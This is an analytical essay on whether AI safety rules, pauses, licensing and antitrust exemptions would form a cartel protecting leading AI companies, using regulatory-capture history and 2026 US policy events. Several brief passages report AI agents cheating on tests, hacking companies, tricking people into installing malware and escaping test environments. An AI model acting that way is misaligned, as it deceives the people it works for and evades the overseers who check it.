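Stigler also studied a rule with a genuine public purpose. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which damaged roads and were taking freight from the railways. States with better roads allowed heavier trucks, which fits a concern for road damage. But states also allowed heavier trucks where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains, even though serving a second station did not make a truck any harder on the road.

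A critic in ProMarket points out that Stigler overstated his claim by writing "as a rule". Stigler's own evidence shows that regulation does not always favour the biggest companies. When the government rationed imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas covering 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest received 3.8%, because small firms had political influence too.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory. A rule can make people safer and still favour large companies, because they can more easily afford to comply. Proving that a new drug is safe costs too much for many small inventors, and the banking reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of business. This version is harder for safety advocates to answer, since it applies even if the danger is real and nobody has corrupted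 the regulator.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how rules that protect an industry can win public support. As a government economist in the 1970s, he had reviewed proposed regulations and expected companies to oppose the expensive ones, but some companies were afraid he would get rid of those rules. Yandle compared these companies to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and gain customers when the law closes bars on Sundays. Baptists support the same law on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass it.

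Yandle has since applied his phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI regulation himself, as Reason's *Bruce Yandle* page shows. Campaigners such as PauseAI would be the Baptists. Their sincerity is no defence, because Yandle's Baptists are sincere too. The bootleggers are harder to identify. Bootleggers profit from Sunday closing because they go on selling while the bars are shut. A law that stopped all frontier training would put the leading AI companies in the position of the bars, unless it left them something to sell that nobody else could offer.

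### The capture argument about AI

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is one of the most persistent critics of AI licensing. When employees of the leading developers asked in July for tools to control the pace of frontier AI development, he called it outrageous that America's two leading labs wanted limits on the whole sector, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). He also predicted that a global body would not restrain China. Thierer has observed that incumbents often write the rules for AI. Another writer, in an article R Street republished, adds that lawmakers lack expertise and ask the firms they want to regulate for help.

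A regulator can come to favour established companies without taking a bribe or a job from them. The economist Alfred Kahn, cited in a 2026 R Street Institute article against state ownership of AI, thought that a commission responsible for an industry's performance is under constant pressure to keep its existing companies healthy. An AI agency could be under strong pressure of this kind, because it might rely on three or four companies for technical knowledge while the armed forces relied on the same companies for software.

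Eric Miller, a technology adviser, applies the argument to Anthropic in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). Dario Amodei had asked for independent safety tests and for the government to be able to block models that fail them. Miller replies that only rich companies could afford the tests and that a start-up with ten employees could not manage the paperwork. If approval cost $50 million, for instance, a company with an annual income of $10 billion would spend 0.5% of it, while a start-up with $20 million could not apply.

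Miller also fears for open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download and run. Amodei has denied wanting to ban them. The AI Daily Brief reports that he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. According to Lawfare, he has also said that rules should spare smaller companies not working at the frontier. But a rule that applies to both open and closed models can still affect them differently. A developer that sells access to a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and switch it off. Nobody can do that with a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a licence that required such monitoring would rule out open-weight models even if it didn't mention them.

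Critics on the left, such as the AI Now Institute and Schneier and Sanders, also fear an alliance between the state and the leading companies. But unlike free-market critics, who usually conclude that the state should do less, they want it to do more while keeping its distance from the companies.

### How states protected the cigarette companies

The American tobacco settlement of 1998 shows how public enforcement can succeed where private coordination has failed. In the early 1990s, four companies sold nearly all the cigarettes in the country but could not keep prices up. *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer 1998) describes how the two largest, Philip Morris and RJR, tried to raise the price of discount brands but got too little cooperation from smaller rivals. On 2 April 1993, known as Marlboro Friday, Philip Morris gave up and cut the wholesale price of Marlboro by 40 cents a pack,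 or about a third.

Five years later the companies settled states' lawsuits over the cost of treating sick smokers. Newspapers put the total at $206 billion. The companies owed only $2.4 billion at the start, and the rest depended on how many cigarettes each sold in future, eventually about 35 cents a pack. This worked like a tax, raising every company's costs by a similar amount, so they could all raise their prices and pass the cost on to smokers. If they had owed fixed sums for past harm, each would still have had a reason to undercut the others. Bulow and Klemperer say that an earlier version of the deal, which the settlement partly copied, had "facilitated collusion among the companies".

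Newcomers could have ruined this arrangement. They had harmed nobody and owed nothing, which would have given them an advantage of 40 cents a pack, counting earlier settlements, on a product that cost 20 cents to make. So the agreement gave the states the job of removing it:

- States were to pass a law making companies that had not signed pay a similar amount per pack into a fund, in case anyone later sued them. The payments were not tax-deductible, so a company needed to raise its price by about 55 cents to cover 35 cents. A state that did not pass the law could lose its whole share of the money.
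- Small companies that signed owed nothing on sales up to 125% of their 1997 level. They could grow by a quarter before the payments began, but a new company had no sales in 1997 and so got no allowance.
- The states promised to compensate the four largest companies if non-signers took more than two percentage points of the market from them.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the fund could hold a company's money for 25 years and calls the result a cartel. A newspaper reported that non-signers were competing strongly with the big companies, which suggests the barrier may have been weaker than its critics allow, though Cato has disputed the report. Bulow still thought in 2006 that the settlement had preserved the companies' profits, according to Stanford GSB (2007).

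The settlement could still have improved public health, because people smoke less when cigarettes cost more. But evidence that a rule makes people safer does not show that it preserves competition. The advertising restrictions are the most relevant part for AI. Bulow and Klemperer supported them to reduce smoking among young people, but argued that they would cost the companies little. Much advertising only moves customers between brands, so a ban on everyone's advertising saves each company money. The companies agreed to give up Joe Camel, a cartoon character, after the first day of talks on the earlier deal.

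The tobacco companies turned against the legislation when other people took over the drafting. Antismoking groups had stayed out of those talks, but they later helped make the resulting Senate bill much tougher. The companies then paid for television advertisements against it, and the bill died in June 1998.

### Release controls without published rules

A different weakness of the US government's control of AI releases in 2026 is that officials used wide discretion and did not publish their rules. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House intervened in its release. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House did so with no specific authority to block a model and no thresholds for when to block one.

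The industry was divided over what should follow. In May, Trump was due to sign an order on voluntary reviews of new models, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and, Lawfare reports, told him that some in the industry feared voluntary reviews would become licensing.

On 2 June Trump signed a revised order. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it directed security agencies to write a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and it let developers ask whether an unreleased model was covered. The government could have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, which *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* describes as longer than a product cycle. The order stated explicitly that it created no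 licensing requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The models returned on 1 July.

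OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". OpenAI had to wait until officials approved a general release in July.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls this a licensing system in practice. By mid-October the government had still not published the framework that the June order required, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model and approve that of a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. He does not claim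 that this has happened.

People disagree about who benefited from the June order. Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, suggest that it may have advanced Anthropic's strategy, because once the government had blocked a model, the company could offer formal licensing as the orderly alternative. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials may have wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with them over military uses of Claude.

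Neither theory is easy to test while the government keeps its reasons secret. The government's action immediately took Anthropic's best products off the market for almost three weeks, which helped its rivals and does not look like protection for a group of incumbents. Amodei had only days earlier asked for the government to have the power to block models. But *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wanted to limit that power to four specific risks, base it on outside assessments and protect it against political favouritism. The government used the power without those safeguards.

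Chilson and Thierer oppose licensing, and Conner wants stronger federal oversight, but all three ask Congress for a statute with clear standards. Their agreement helps the safety advocates in one respect, because the government took control of releases even without a statute, and companies had no published rule to challenge.

### Who gains from a halt, and who from a licence?

Safety advocates answer the capture argument by saying that a halt at the frontier would hurt the leading companies most, that a threshold would exempt small developers, and that the public can contest and repeal a law. Whether these answers hold depends on what the law does. A halt stops everyone at the same limit, while a licence lets approved companies exceed it. The effect of a halt also depends on whether the limit is above or below the models already on sale.

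| | Halt at or above today's best models | Halt below them, with existing models still on sale | Licence to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading companies** | Save on training, but lose growth and eventually their lead | Save on training and keep products that nobody may match | Keep improving, with fewer new rivals |
| **Newcomers** | Can catch up | Cannot catch up | Need approval to compete at the frontier |
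| **Customers** | Wait for better models, but may pay less for current ones | Wait for better models and may pay more | Get better models, but from fewer companies |

A halt might raise the leaders' profits at first, for the same reason that a ban on advertising could help cigarette companies. Suppose two AI companies each earn $10 billion a year after the cost of running their models, but each spends $8 billion of that on training new ones, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other, and so makes $2 billion. If a law stops both from training, they keep their customers and make $10 billion each. These figures are hypothetical, but Schneier and Sanders's observation that a frontier model loses its value within months suggests that much real training is defensive in this way.

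The gain would not last if newcomers could train models up to the same limit, because they would eventually sell equally good products and competition would drive prices down. The leaders would also lose the growth that their investors are paying for. Cigarette companies were dividing a shrinking market, whereas Anthropic has spoken of a potential $30 trillion market. If better models would have raised each company's annual profit to $50 billion within a few years, a long halt would cost the companies far more than it saved them. So the advocates are probably right about a long halt that lets others catch up, but they may be wrong about a short one.

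Safety advocates' answer to the cartel charge is weakest when the limit is set below the leaders' existing models, as it is in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The treaty would shelter today's leaders from newcomers, even though Scher and colleagues have no commercial stake to protect. Existing open-weight models would provide some competition, since anyone can offer them. A legislature could also tax the leaders' extra profit or make them withdraw their stronger models, though withdrawal would hurt customers badly.

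A licence fits Stigler's theory much better, because the leading companies can keep growing while the cost of approval discourages newcomers. To limit this kind of damage, the government could sell the licences, as Bulow and Klemperer proposed for cigarettes, with a set number on sale that falls each year. Selling rights to train AI models would give the public some of the value that scarcity creates, though the richest companies could outbid everyone else.

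Thresholds protect small developers for now, because few of them can afford to train a frontier model. But the exemption shrinks each time a government lowers the limit to keep up with more efficient training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recommend regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. Small firms would then stay exempt no matter how efficient they became, even if one of them built a dangerous model. A government therefore cannot keep entry completely free and also cover every dangerous developer.

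Foreign competition creates a similar conflict. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. The figure leaves out customers who buy directly from AI companies, but it shows that many users can use non-American models. American licensing would therefore be unlikely to keep prices high unless the government also banned foreign models. It would also do little to stop dangerous development abroad. A treaty that bound China would close this safety gap, but it would also remove customers' alternative to American models.

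A captured rule can be repealed, as happened with airline regulation. President Carter appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, where Kahn decided that capture had gone too far for reform and worked with Congress to dismantle the agency. In 1978 Congress voted to end the board's control over routes and fares. The AI Daily Brief's warning that power handed to government "does not come back" is therefore too strong. But the airlines had already enjoyed 40 years of protection, whereas the cigarette companies' attempt to raise discount prices had failed within months. Yandle thought that reform usually needs an outside shock, such as new technology or a change in costs, and that it is especially hard when moral campaigners and profit-seekers support the same rule.

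### Telling a safety rule from a protected market

Most of these cases turn on the details of the rule, and five features are worth checking:

- Who writes it. The tobacco companies negotiated their settlement with state officials and lawyers, while the smokers who would pay for it had no say. Companies will lobby over any AI law, so it helps if legislators publish drafts and campaigners without a financial interest take part.
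- Whether it binds the leaders. A rule that requires only the tests a leading company already runs costs that company almost nothing.
- Whether entry stays open. A newcomer should be free to do whatever an established company may do, on the same terms.
- Whether prices stay free. A limit on dangerous training has no need to mention prices, sales or market shares. A clause like the states' promise to compensate cigarette companies for lost customers is a strong sign of protection.
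- How it ends. An expiry date or a published condition makes supporters justify the rule again. If an agency can simply decide to continue, the rule may outlast the danger.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does well on who writes the rules and on prices, but badly on whether new firms can enter the market. The 2026 release controls bound the leading developers, but officials wrote them in secret and could end them at will. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, the halt might turn into a licensing system once the new federal agency began to review models, and the agency would have to decide whom to approve.

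The last feature can conflict with safety. An expiry date limits how long a captured rule can survive, but it also lets developers prepare to race again when the rule ends. Rivals can be more confident that the others will not restart if the rule is hard to repeal, but advocates who want that durability have to accept that a badly designed halt would also be hard to end.

### The power of the enforcer

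A government that enforces a limit on AI gains power, even if no company profits from the limit. When a company needs approval to earn money from a new model, officials can ask for something in return. The James Madison Institute fears that officials would start with reasonable safety conditions and later restrict models' output. The R Street Institute points to broadcasting, where the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened stations' licences because he disliked their coverage. Conner imagines a government giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other.

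A halt gives officials less to bargain with than licensing does, because they can't sell permission to train models beyond a set limit if the statute forbids everyone to exceed it. Officials could still inspect their enemies more often than their friends, and a halt needs more surveillance than licensing to catch secret training. Thierer had already warned in 2023 that stopping unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance, according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*.

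Conner would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but would require the government to disclose the decision and let the company challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to overrule the decision. These safeguards would have helped Anthropic in June, when it had to switch off its models without a public explanation. They would work less well if the evidence of danger were secret, as it might be for a model that could help attack a power grid.

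Government enforcement could still concentrate power if a government exempted its own laboratories. If a law stopped private developers but let the armed forces continue, the state would become the protected incumbent, with a lead that no company could lawfully challenge. A halt meant to prevent concentrated power would therefore have to bind the government that enforced it, and give inspectors outside the executive branch the right to check that the government complied.

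## What should companies do while governments refuse to act?

Safety advocates want governments to set the limit, so their plan stalls if governments decline. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration rejected calls to slow AI development and refused to grant companies an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The companies still had to decide whether to hold back alone, cooperate as far as the law allowed, or carry on.

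### What the Trump administration said

President Trump answered Amodei's essay within two days. On 14 September he dismissed fears of runaway AI in a string of social media posts, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was on stage at an event, and said the push for a slowdown was politically motivated. Huang, whose company sells chips to the companies that would slow down, also played down the risks.

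The Associated Press reports that Trump said efforts to limit AI were part of a "conspiracy" and asked why AI leaders wanted regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". On 19 September he said he would form an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar", but gave little detail.

His question is hard to reconcile with the administration's later complaint that the companies were digging a moat. Rules that bankrupted the leading companies would not protect them from challengers. Officials could reply that only the exemption was a moat, since it would cost the companies nothing. But then they would need a different reason to refuse regulation.

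David Sacks, who chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and had been the White House AI adviser until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he said they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

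Sacks told Bloomberg the next day that making a safe product was a basic duty, and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over it. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, that a company releasing unsafe AI could face civil or even criminal cases. He would accept some transparency and auditing rules if the auditors were independent, but he doubted the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

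Liability is a good remedy for ordinary harm, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records, but a poor one for a catastrophe that costs more than the company can pay. Under stricter European Union rules that apply from 9 December 2026, people harmed by defective software will not have to prove that its maker was careless. But victims of a catastrophe could still lose more than the company can pay.

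Sacks's advice is also ambiguous. If he meant that each company should stop on its own, he was recommending the choice that leaves a developer worst off in the payoff table. He describes the industry as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and if so, a slowdown by one would mostly help the other. If he meant that the companies should agree to stop together, he was recommending the cartel he had just condemned. His approval would not protect them in court, just as official approval did not protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

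### The exemption in Congress

Before Amodei asked for a waiver, members of Congress were already trying to let AI companies coordinate a delay. In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed an exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill on 13 July, according to the Congressional Record for that day. Ten days later they introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

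The sponsors presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese spying. In the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), they emphasise the theft of American models and "distillation", in which a rival copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers. They do not mention pauses. But the bill would protect two kinds of cooperation:

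- Companies could exchange information and help one another with a listed security risk.
- They could agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI to reduce such a risk, provided they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

The listed risks include AI that helps people build weapons, AI that escapes human oversight, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes these outcomes substantially more likely. The bill would therefore cover much of what frightened the signers of the July statement. It also covers the agreement itself, while the sponsors' own amendment covered only exchanges of information and help for coordinating a delay.

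Suppose two developers find that their unreleased models could help a novice make a biological weapon, and they agree to stop training for six months. They would send the Justice Department a notice describing the risk and the pause. The department could not veto the pause, but the attorney general could ask a court to stop it, for instance by showing that the pause would probably increase overall security risks.

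If a subscriber sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill allows no more than an "insubstantial part" of their conduct to serve any other purpose. A pause can save a company billions of dollars in training costs, so an email from a finance director welcoming the savings could damage the defence. A cautious lawyer might still advise the company not to join.

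The bill also has weaknesses from the critics' point of view. The department would have to keep the notices secret, so customers might never learn what the companies had agreed. The sponsors say the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing and market division, but its clause on those practices applies only to exchanges of information and help. Companies agreeing to a delay would face only the general test of purpose, which an agreement on prices should fail.

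An exemption could also make a pause easier to enforce. Courts do not normally enforce a contract that violates antitrust law. If Congress made a joint pause lawful, developers could agree to pay damages for breaking it and sue anyone who cheated. In the payoff table, damages of more than 2 points would make pausing the better choice if cheats were always caught. Unlike a statute, though, the agreement would not bind developers who refused to sign.

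According to Gold, the senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill before September. Amodei's essay then drew attention to the idea, and Hawley and Cruz denounced it. On 12 November, Congress was still arguing over the bill, and Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure on weapons technology (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). Any exemption in the bill was therefore not yet law, and the companies entered December without one they could rely on.

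Some members of Congress wanted to regulate the companies instead. In September senators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A duty of care might make developers more careful, but it would still let a company keep up any pace it could defend as reasonable.

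### What companies can do without an exemption

Sam Altman said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but saw no need to wait for one before giving the public more confidence in its safety. He was right about outside evaluators, because Anthropic and OpenAI could each bring them in alone, without an antitrust waiver. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees the kind of access its own staff have (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four outside organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

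The evaluators can publish their findings, but both companies can remove some confidential information first. This only partly answers Karpf's worry about evaluators who depend on the companies they watch. The evaluators also can't make a company slow down, but they can tell its rivals and the public how fast it is going. That matters because companies are more likely to hold back if they can see others doing so.

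A company can also slow down a little and still compete. It may lose some sales if it adds a month of testing before each release, but it could lose its place at the frontier if it stops training for a year. Companies acting alone will probably choose precautions that let them keep up, even if the danger calls for more.

Hanley and Rao regard the request for an exemption as a ruse, but they would let companies talk about safety under a suitable structure until Washington takes the lead. Trade associations already have rules for meetings between competitors. A lawyer approves the agenda and attends, someone keeps minutes, and members do not discuss prices or unreleased products. Under similar rules, engineers from two AI companies could compare how their models had escaped from a test environment and develop a common test for dangerous capabilities, but they could not discuss when to train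 or release their next models.

Such rules would answer much of the cartel charge because they would keep the engineers' meetings separate from any deal between executives. They would also rule out a coordinated pause. Companies that followed them would know more about the danger but would still decide separately how fast to develop AI.

### The state legislators' request

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five state legislators who sponsored frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California asked all the frontier companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it together, and third parties would verify it. The signers included Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator.

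They published the statement on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay and on the same day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. They were reacting to reports that AI agents had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that the companies should continue it until safety research had clearly overtaken the growth in capabilities.

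Bores and colleagues said the framework should not replace state, federal or international action. They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, which is an unusual argument for legislators to make.

The request also had a serious legal problem. Felstead considers a direct agreement between developers the riskiest way to arrange a pause, and a public statement by five state legislators would not protect a company that joined such an agreement. Wiener and his colleagues could have proposed a law for a state to impose and supervise the limits itself, as California did with raisins, but passing it would have taken time, and companies could have moved the work elsewhere.

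Independent verification would have made the framework more credible to the companies and more useful to a plaintiff. The legislators did not say what the companies should limit, how long the limits should last, or how to punish a company that cheated, so the companies would have set the terms that matter most for safety and competition.

### How safety campaigners responded

Some safety groups had supported an exemption before the September dispute. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI endorsed Schiff and Banks's bill in July. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI argued that if companies could coordinate without legal risk, they would "lose the excuse for staying silent". The groups talked mainly about sharing warnings of threats such as theft and loss of control, so their support does not show that they would accept a private pause in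 place of a law.

Schnabel and Crane (2026) also defended the exemption in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, saying it would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. That is a stronger argument for sharing information than for an agreed delay, because the delay is what competition law is most likely to forbid.

Groups campaigning for a treaty or a ban kept their attention on governments. Eleven days after Amodei's essay, Miotti of ControlAI called for an immediate ban on superintelligence. The French group Pause IA marched in November to ask Trump and Xi for a treaty. PauseAI expects no company to stop on its own, so it could hardly treat a private pact as a solution. But it has protested against Google DeepMind for allegedly breaking its safety promises, which makes sense only if voluntary promises have some value.

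The Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes a similar view of gradual progress between governments. Its draft treaty would ban large training runs, but its drafters expect a joint declaration and exchanges of information to come first. Soares objected in July that employees of AI companies were understating the danger. A pact that slowed development by a year or two would fall far short of the decades-long halt the institute considers necessary. These groups can welcome private restraint as a first step without contradicting their own arguments, which give them no reason to stop there.

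In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, recommends that any limits on American developers give way to international ones as early as feasible. It also considers a system that would reward companies for lowering the risk from their models, which would give them a reason to agree on safer training methods, even ones ten times less efficient. But somebody would have to judge each company's risk, and the group warns that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse that power.

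### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced AI models. The nonprofits sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited warnings by the companies' own leaders as evidence of the danger, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

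Four of these companies were already facing the class action by subscribers, who say the companies illegally agreed to slow down. The other plaintiffs say it is illegal for the companies to continue. The companies could satisfy both groups by each deciding independently to stop, though a court order would give them more assurance that their rivals would stop too.

Such an order would not be a cartel, because the companies would be obeying a court and not one another. It would also need no help from Trump or Congress. But it would not bind a Chinese developer, or an American one that the nonprofits had not sued. Judges may be reluctant to set the pace of a whole industry, especially when legislators are still debating it. California law also requires private plaintiffs to show that the unfair practice cost them money or property, which is hard to do for a disaster that has not happened. In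 2023 the state's Supreme Court let a medical association meet that requirement by showing it had spent resources responding to the practice, so the nonprofits may be able to meet it the same way.

A settlement would be more suspicious than an injunction. The cigarette companies used their settlement to raise prices together and discourage newcomers. If all five AI companies negotiated a slowdown with the nonprofits, they would also be agreeing with each other to limit output. A judge would need to examine the terms as carefully as an antitrust court would.

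The lawsuit could also discourage executives from speaking honestly about AI's dangers. A chief executive who warns that AI might kill people is now supplying evidence to people who want to shut down the company, so others may decide to say less.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Britain will lead the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

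The G20 includes the United States and China, so it could bring in the two countries that matter most. But the compact would need their consent, and Trump had rejected global regulation of AI less than two weeks earlier. The topics Burnham listed do not include a limit on training. A government could accept all of them and still let its companies race, as long as humans remained nominally in charge.

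Independent checks and incident reports would still help prepare for a treaty, because inspectors would need common ways to test models and investigate accidents. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham suggested international principles should come before a British AI bill. That suggestion is less convincing, because Parliament could regulate Google DeepMind without waiting for other G20 members, and would learn something about enforcement by doing so.

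### Do interim steps lead to a law or replace one?

Voluntary measures have sometimes prepared the way for law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own policies for catastrophic risks before any government required them to. California's 2025 law, which Wiener sponsored, then made the largest developers publish such policies and let the state fine them for breaking the rules. The legislators could see from the existing policies that the requirement was practical.

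Public pressure led American comic book publishers to make a private agreement that removed the pressure for legislation and hurt a competitor. In 1954 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether comics encouraged juvenile crime. Publishers responded with a code and a seal of approval, and many distributors refused to handle comics without the seal. Congress passed no law. The code also banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles, which hurt EC Comics, a publisher known for its horror stories.

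An agreement is more likely to have this effect if it requires little of the companies that sign it. AI companies that promise only to share test results lose little and can tell Congress that they have dealt with the problem. But if they agree to stop training, they lose more with every month that companies outside the agreement continue, which gives them a commercial reason to ask for a law that binds everyone. Their request would be self-interested, but it would add to the demand for a law.

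Companies could also publish the terms of an interim agreement, share the evaluators' findings with governments, and set an early expiry date, all of which would make the agreement less likely to replace a law. Governments would learn from the findings which forms of checking work, and the expiry date would bring the question back to legislators.

Supporting an interim step can weaken the advocates' answer to the cartel charge, depending mainly on whether the step requires rivals to agree with one another and on who sets the terms.

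| Step | Must rivals agree to hold back? | Who sets the terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down alone | No | The company |
| Outside evaluators | No | Each company and its evaluators |
| Structured safety talks | No | The companies, within antitrust law |
| The state legislators' pacing framework | Yes | The companies |
| A joint delay under Schiff and Banks's bill | Yes | The companies, after notifying the Justice Department |
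| A court order in the Public Citizen case | No | A judge |
| The Manchester Compact | No | Governments |

Advocates can support most of these steps without defending a cartel. The exception is the pacing framework, which would have competitors restrict output on terms they negotiate themselves. An advocate who supports it has to explain why that is acceptable. Schiff and Banks's bill would give such an agreement some public authority, because Congress would have allowed it. But the companies would still choose the terms, and the public might not see them.

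An advocate who says voluntary restraint always fails would have to explain why this pact is worth trying. A more consistent position is that a pact might hold for a while but nobody should rely on it. On that view, Bores and colleagues have a reasonable case if they are right that a catastrophe could come before a law. Critics who think the danger is remote, or that Congress could act quickly if it wanted to, will see the pact as the cartel they warned about.
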